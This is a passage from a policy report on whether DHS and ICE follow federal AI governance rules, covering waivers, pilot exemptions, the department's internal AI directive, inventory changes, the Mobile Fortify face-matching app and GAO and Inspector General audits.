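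The operational ground for a waiver is the easier one to interpret broadly, because OMB does not define "unacceptable" or "critical" and much of what DHS does at the border could plausibly be called critical. However, the officer must reassess a waiver if circumstances change significantly and certify every year that it is still valid. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the supporting evidence, and report any revocation.

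The agency must also publish a summary and justification of each waiver, as far as law and policy allow, or announce that it has none. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set a deadline of April 3, 2026 for the summaries. For uses it keeps off its public inventory, an agency must still publish how many have a waiver and how many requirements it waived for each.

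Hysen issued no waivers for deployed uses in 2024. In its 2025 compliance plan, DHS said that its Chief AI Officer would consult the component's senior AI official before granting a waiver, record waived practices in the inventory and reconsider them annually, according to FedScoop. The plan did not say whether the officer had granted any. None of the roughly 20 agency plans that FedScoop found reported approving a waiver, and four agencies said they had no use that needed one.

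No DHS waiver has become public since. That could mean that DHS has met the practices, or that officials have found less conspicuous ways to avoid them. If DHS determines that a use is not high-impact, none of the seven practices applies to it. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026) reported that several agencies revised their inventories around the April deadline and that some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. The government-wide inventory listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. DHS's 46 probably made up about two-fifths of them.

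### Pilots and the duty to stop

M-24-10 had no general exemption for pilots. An agency could skip the required practices while evaluating a product it might buy, or while testing AI under controlled conditions to meet the memo's requirements, but neither exclusion covered real-world use. OMB encouraged agencies to finish testing with small releases under strong safeguards.

M-25-21 exempts a pilot if it meets four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The Chief AI Officer must certify that it may go forward, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. When possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

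OMB sets no maximum number of users or months for a pilot, so much depends on the Chief AI Officer's judgment. The exemption refers to a "proposed" use, which does not easily describe a tool already in regular service, such as the license plate reader that ICE relabeled as a pilot in 2026. Pilots also get less public scrutiny, because OMB requires answers about testing, monitoring, appeals and the other practices only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

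If a high-impact use does not comply and no exception applies, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality but can keep the rest of the system. For example, ICE could turn off an AI feature that ranks records and let officers keep searching the same database by hand. OMB also expects agencies to have a plan for suspending AI that performs poorly until they fix it.

The process was loose before the deadline, as one ICE tool shows. In January 2026 ICE began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' resumes. The inventory classed the tool as high-impact and listed its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review as still in progress, FedScoop reported. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before deployment, but it also gave agencies until April 3 to document the practices, and DHS may have read the later date as a grace period. That reading makes much more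 sense for systems that were already running when OMB issued the memo than for one that ICE launched nine months later. ICE had retired the tool by July, for unknown reasons.

### DHS's own prohibitions and the power to waive them

The January 2025 version of Directive 139-08, DHS's internal rulebook, replaced a 2023 policy statement that only briefly covered prohibited uses. The directive banned relying solely on AI for enforcement and using it for improper mass surveillance. FedScoop reported that it also prohibited profiling people or making decisions about them through "unlawful or improper consideration" of factors such as race, religion, emotional state and predictions of future behavior. Staff also could not share data or AI outputs with outsiders who would use them in violation of law or policy.

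These bans are narrower than they may seem. ICE was still using the Hurricane Score, which predicted future behavior, a year after the directive took effect, so DHS evidently did not consider that kind of prediction improper.

The September 2026 revision kept the surveillance ban with minimal changes. Wilkinson reported that it removed or edited passages on equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability, and directed DHS to share its custom-built AI models and code more widely. Bowman thought the sharing could improve transparency, but he warned that a component might adopt a model that DHS had reviewed for a different mission with different privacy and civil rights problems.

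The more serious change is a clause that lets the Chief AI Officer waive the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions. Waivers must comply with law and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, still called the clause "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through", arguing that a capable officer could write a justification that explained away any conflict with other policies.

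No waiver can make an illegal use lawful, but the officer could, for example, permit improper but legal surveillance, or an enforcement action based solely on an AI output. If the use is high-impact, M-25-21's human oversight requirement would still prevent such an enforcement action, but the same officer can waive that requirement too if one of OMB's two grounds applies. The OMB waiver would at least have to be recertified every year and reported outside the department, whereas the directive's waivers, as Bowman pointed out, involve no notice to Congress or the public.

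The clause may soon matter in practice to ICE. In September 2026 it awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people and spot potential crime and fraud before it happens. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency's AI use is subject to the applicable governance, documentation and reporting requirements. The spokesperson added that if the contractor uses AI for this work, ICE's own information office will assess whether that use is consistent with the revised directive.

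## How to check whether DHS kept to its plans

Outsiders can't inspect the department's AI systems, so they rely mainly on its AI use case inventory. DHS has published one every year since 2022 (DHS, 2024) and sometimes revises an inventory partway through the year. It reissued the 2024 inventory on April 30, 2025, according to the American Immigration Council, an immigrant advocacy group. It posted the 2025 inventory in January 2026 and updated it in July. A reader who saves each version can see what DHS changed.

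To check an entry:

1. Find the deployment stage and start date. The entry for a pilot can leave out most of the safeguards.
2. Find the impact status. If DHS presumed the use to be high-impact and then determined otherwise, look for a reason that deals with how officers use the output.
3. Go through the minimum practices one at a time. "In progress" means that the practice wasn't fully in place when DHS wrote the entry. A plain "yes" reveals nothing about the results.
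4. Compare the entry with earlier versions.

### Checking one entry: Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and CBP officers use to identify people in the field. An officer captures someone's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the images to CBP's matching systems, which return possible matches with names and dates of birth. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported that the January 2026 inventory was the first official confirmation that the technology company NEC supplies the app. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents had used them while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

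The first two checks are easy. ICE lists the app as high-impact and as deployed since May 20, 2025, so all seven minimum practices apply and there is no determination to question. CBP also lists the app as high-impact in its own entry.

In January, the third check turned up serious gaps. FedScoop reported that ICE had been using the app for eight months but was still working on the impact assessment and had not identified the potential impacts. ICE had not finished developing a way to monitor for security problems or violations of privacy and civil liberties. It also had no suitable fail-safe and no process for appealing a result.

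By the time of the update, ICE had changed its answer on monitoring to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) noted that the entry gives no monitoring results or performance rate. ICE probably changed its other answers too, since FedScoop found that DHS had generally filled in the safeguard sections for high-impact uses. But neither outlet describes what ICE now says about the impact assessment, the fail-safe or appeals.

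Testing is harder to check. ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, so a reader has to look for the test evidence in CBP's entries. Biometric Update pointed out that the same CBP systems verify travelers at airports and border crossings, and that the inventory has no single description of how the pieces fit together. The tests are supposed to reflect expected real use. Travelers at an airport usually stand still, in good light, in front of a fixed camera, so good results there would not show that the app works on the street, where an officer may get a blurred photo of someone turning away.

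The missing error rate matters more because the databases are so large. If a search covered all 1.2 billion images and the software wrongly matched only one pair of faces in a billion, each search would still produce about one false match on average. Real searches may cover far fewer images, and the system may filter out weak matches, but a reader can't estimate the risk without knowing those details.

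Privacy impact assessments offer a partial cross-check. Federal law requires agencies to publish them for many systems that collect personal information, and they can be more detailed than inventory entries. A coalition letter posted by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2025), objected that ICE had not done one specifically for Mobile Fortify, and cited an internal DHS privacy analysis that found one was required. An assessment of a related system might address some of the same issues, but it would be a poor substitute if it did not consider officers scanning faces on the street.

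### What the missed deadline proves

DHS's updated inventory was due on April 3, 2026, also the deadline for documenting the minimum practices. FedScoop reported that DHS posted it in July and did not respond to a request for comment. EconoTimes dates the update to June 12. Both could be right if DHS completed the file in June and took about a month to post it. The latest event FedScoop mentions from the file is the June 11 launch of the Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine, which fits that explanation.

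The delay proves that DHS missed a reporting deadline, but not that it was using noncompliant AI in the meantime. Staff could have finished an assessment in March and published the answer in July. The update doesn't prove that DHS was compliant on April 3 either, because a "yes" in July would also be true if the practice began in June.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that everyone should have "pretty big questions" about what happened between April and July. Mobile Fortify is a good reason to ask them. After the January inventory, ICE had about nine weeks to finish the impact assessment, have it independently reviewed and set up the missing safeguards. That was possible, but ICE had not done it in the previous eight months. If ICE missed the deadline, it had to stop using the app's AI unless the Chief AI Officer granted a waiver. Neither FedScoop nor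 EconoTimes mentions a pause or a waiver.

The signed impact assessment would help settle the question, especially if it is dated. Anyone can request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, but DHS could withhold parts of the assessment.

### What changed between versions

Comparing the January and July inventories reveals problems that neither would show alone.

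| Tool | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis | Deployed, with safeguards in progress | Pilot, with no information on safeguards |
| ICE's Real-Time Language Translation Services | Not yet deployed, no start date | Deployed since June 2025 |
| The Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD, for spotting people in distress in the water | Pilot | Retired |
| The Transportation Security Administration's AskTSA, for sorting and summarizing customer queries | Listed | Entry deleted |

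The license plate tool is the most worrying of these. DHS had said it became operational in September 2025. By July 2026, ICE had moved it back to a pilot without explanation and removed everything about its safeguards. Bowman acknowledged to FedScoop that the deleted answers had all read "in-progress", so the deletion removed little information.

Removing the answers may have been proper, since OMB does not require them for a pilot, but it is doubtful whether the tool meets M-25-21's conditions for a pilot. An agency could have a good reason to scale back a tool it had deployed too soon, but ICE has not said that it scaled this one back. If it changed only the label, it avoided the deadline without fixing anything. The date of the Chief AI Officer's certification also matters, because if it came after April 3, ICE would have needed another justification for running the tool between those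 dates, such as having met all the practices or obtained a waiver.

The July entry for the translation tool names the vendor's product, Microsoft Azure, and describes the risks and what ICE is doing about them. Bowman called it "what a good disclosure looks like". But the entry also shows that ICE had been using the tool since June 2025, even though the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed. Bowman described it as a high-impact tool used in immigration interviews and said that ICE had hidden it from the public, "intentionally or not".

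An error in a tool's listed stage affects other fields too. As long as ICE listed the tool as not yet deployed, it did not have to publish answers about most of the safeguards, and a reader would have had no reason to ask for them. The listed stage is therefore worth checking against other evidence, such as contracts, news reports and accounts from people who have seen the tool used.

Similarly, DHS listed the Coast Guard's high-impact tool as a pilot in January, although it had been operational since September 2024, FedScoop reported. DHS gave no reason for deleting the entry for AskTSA, which had been in use since December 2024. The tool sounds low-risk, but deleting its entry makes the inventory less useful as a record, because a reader can't tell whether the agency stopped using the tool, merged it with another entry or decided that it was not AI.

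### What the official reviewers checked

Two government watchdogs have examined DHS's records. The department's Inspector General released an audit on January 30, 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. The audit assessed how far DHS had developed and carried out policies to govern its AI. Nextgov reported that the auditors praised the department for appointing a Chief AI Officer, reviewing components' use cases and setting up working groups, but listed 20 areas for improvement. The most serious findings were the unfinished 2020 strategy and inadequate monitoring for privacy and civil rights.

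The Inspector General also found that DHS had left 66 use cases from its internal inventory off the public one without formal justification, EconoTimes reported. The omissions may have been allowed, because OMB lets agencies keep some sensitive uses off the public list.

Records that immigrant rights groups obtained through a lawsuit suggest that DHS's public inventory once left out many of its AI tools. Lawfare reported that ICE was operating about 42 AI tools in May 2024, but only 23 appeared in the inventory. CBP had about 75 systems, 62 of them active, and it now publicly lists about 60 active uses. The similar CBP totals are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that the same tools are on both lists.

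A later outside report also claimed that more than 60 uses remained undisclosed, according to Biometric Update. This may be the Inspector General's count of 66. If so, it could be out of date, because DHS disclosed many more uses in December 2024.

GAO has mainly checked whether the inventory is complete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that only 5 of the 20 agencies with AI uses had provided comprehensive information about each use. It recommended that DHS add the missing information, and DHS agreed, but GAO still found gaps in the department's 2023 inventory. EconoTimes reported that GAO concluded in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information. EconoTimes added that this did not establish whether any system was accurate or what effects it had.

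DHS deserves credit for closing those gaps. However, GAO reached its conclusion about two months before the April deadline, and it concerned an inventory that showed ICE had not finished Mobile Fortify's safeguards. DHS could close the gaps without finishing the safeguards because an answer of "in progress" completes the inventory field.

DHS has also improved how it checks entries. GAO had found that the department did not verify whether its entries were AI, and DHS issued new guidance in response in October 2024. Each component now has an inventory manager who is responsible for accuracy and consults people who know the tool. A department-level official then reviews the submissions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the guidance and marks the recommendation to verify entries as implemented. But fifteen months later, the new procedure did not stop DHS from listing the translation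 tool as not yet deployed.

In the same audit, GAO also did a more thorough check, on a cybersecurity tool that detects personal information so that DHS does not share it unnecessarily. GAO compared the department's management of the tool with 11 recommended practices and found that DHS had fully implemented four, partly implemented five and not implemented two. DHS had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data was reliable. By January 2025 it had done both, and its analysts had a dashboard for monthly checks of measures such as the rate of false detections.

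This tool was fairly modest, but the audit produced much better evidence than an inventory entry can. A similar audit of Mobile Fortify would be far more valuable. GAO or the Inspector General could ask CBP for the test data and find out how often officers have acted on a false match.

### Why complete entries can still be thin

Just Security found that CBP gave the same statement about risks in every 2024 inventory entry for a rights-impacting or safety-impacting use that had no extension. These entries made up a third of the department's deployed uses in those categories. CBP wrote that it had tested the system in real-world conditions and that "risks have been identified and mitigated". It added that details might be sensitive for law enforcement and that DHS was still reviewing what it could disclose.

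DHS can have good reason to withhold sensitive information. CBP's Passenger Targeting and Vetting system, for example, analyzes travel patterns to choose passengers for extra scrutiny, and smugglers would benefit from knowing which patterns it looks for.

The argument is much weaker for CBP One, a public app that people used to seek asylum appointments at the border. CBP gave the same statement for this app, even though critics had widely reported its faults, including failures to recognize people with darker skin. DHS had also published a detailed privacy assessment of the app's AI a few months earlier. Just Security reasonably doubted that everything about the app's risks was sensitive, and noted that CBP had said only that the information "may" be. CBP shut the app down on January 20, 2025.

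Agencies can also be vague without claiming secrecy. USCIS listed some quite specific risks of ARGOS, a tool that helps analysts look for fraud by companies that use the government's system for checking whether employees are allowed to work. These included search engine rankings skewing the results and the software failing to recognize sarcasm. But USCIS explained its response in terms that Just Security called "essentially indecipherable to an outsider", such as "bias monitoring". It did not say which biases it monitored or how much bias would lead it to act.

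Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) are harsher in their later Just Security analysis, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*. They argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, they also contend that the public has too little detail to assess the risks and effects of specific systems.

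GAO's finding does not contradict the first charge, because GAO reviewed the January version, before DHS missed its deadline and downgraded a CBP identity tool without explanation. The second charge would hold even if DHS had followed every reporting rule, because OMB does not require agencies to publish their test results.

DHS could publish more results without giving away its methods, as it did in 2024 when it summarized its bias tests of the Hurricane Score. Publishing a false match rate for Mobile Fortify would do little to help someone evade the app, and it would help a judge or lawyer assess an arrest.

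DHS has a reasonable record compared with other agencies. Its public list of AI uses grew from 67 in 2023 to 158 active ones in December 2024. Just Security called this "a significant achievement" and said the inventory was more transparent than those of its peers. New America also called it an important improvement. After a government shutdown delayed agencies' inventories, DHS was among the first to contribute a substantial one to the government-wide collection in January 2026, according to FedScoop.

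Critics also gave DHS some credit for the July update. Bowman told FedScoop that the department deserved credit for revisiting the inventory "rather than just letting it gather dust for a year". Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from DHS, because the public should not have to wait a full year for important changes. The praise is fair for the corrected start date of the translation tool, which DHS might otherwise have left wrong until the next annual inventory, but less fair for the answers about safeguards, which OMB had required by April.
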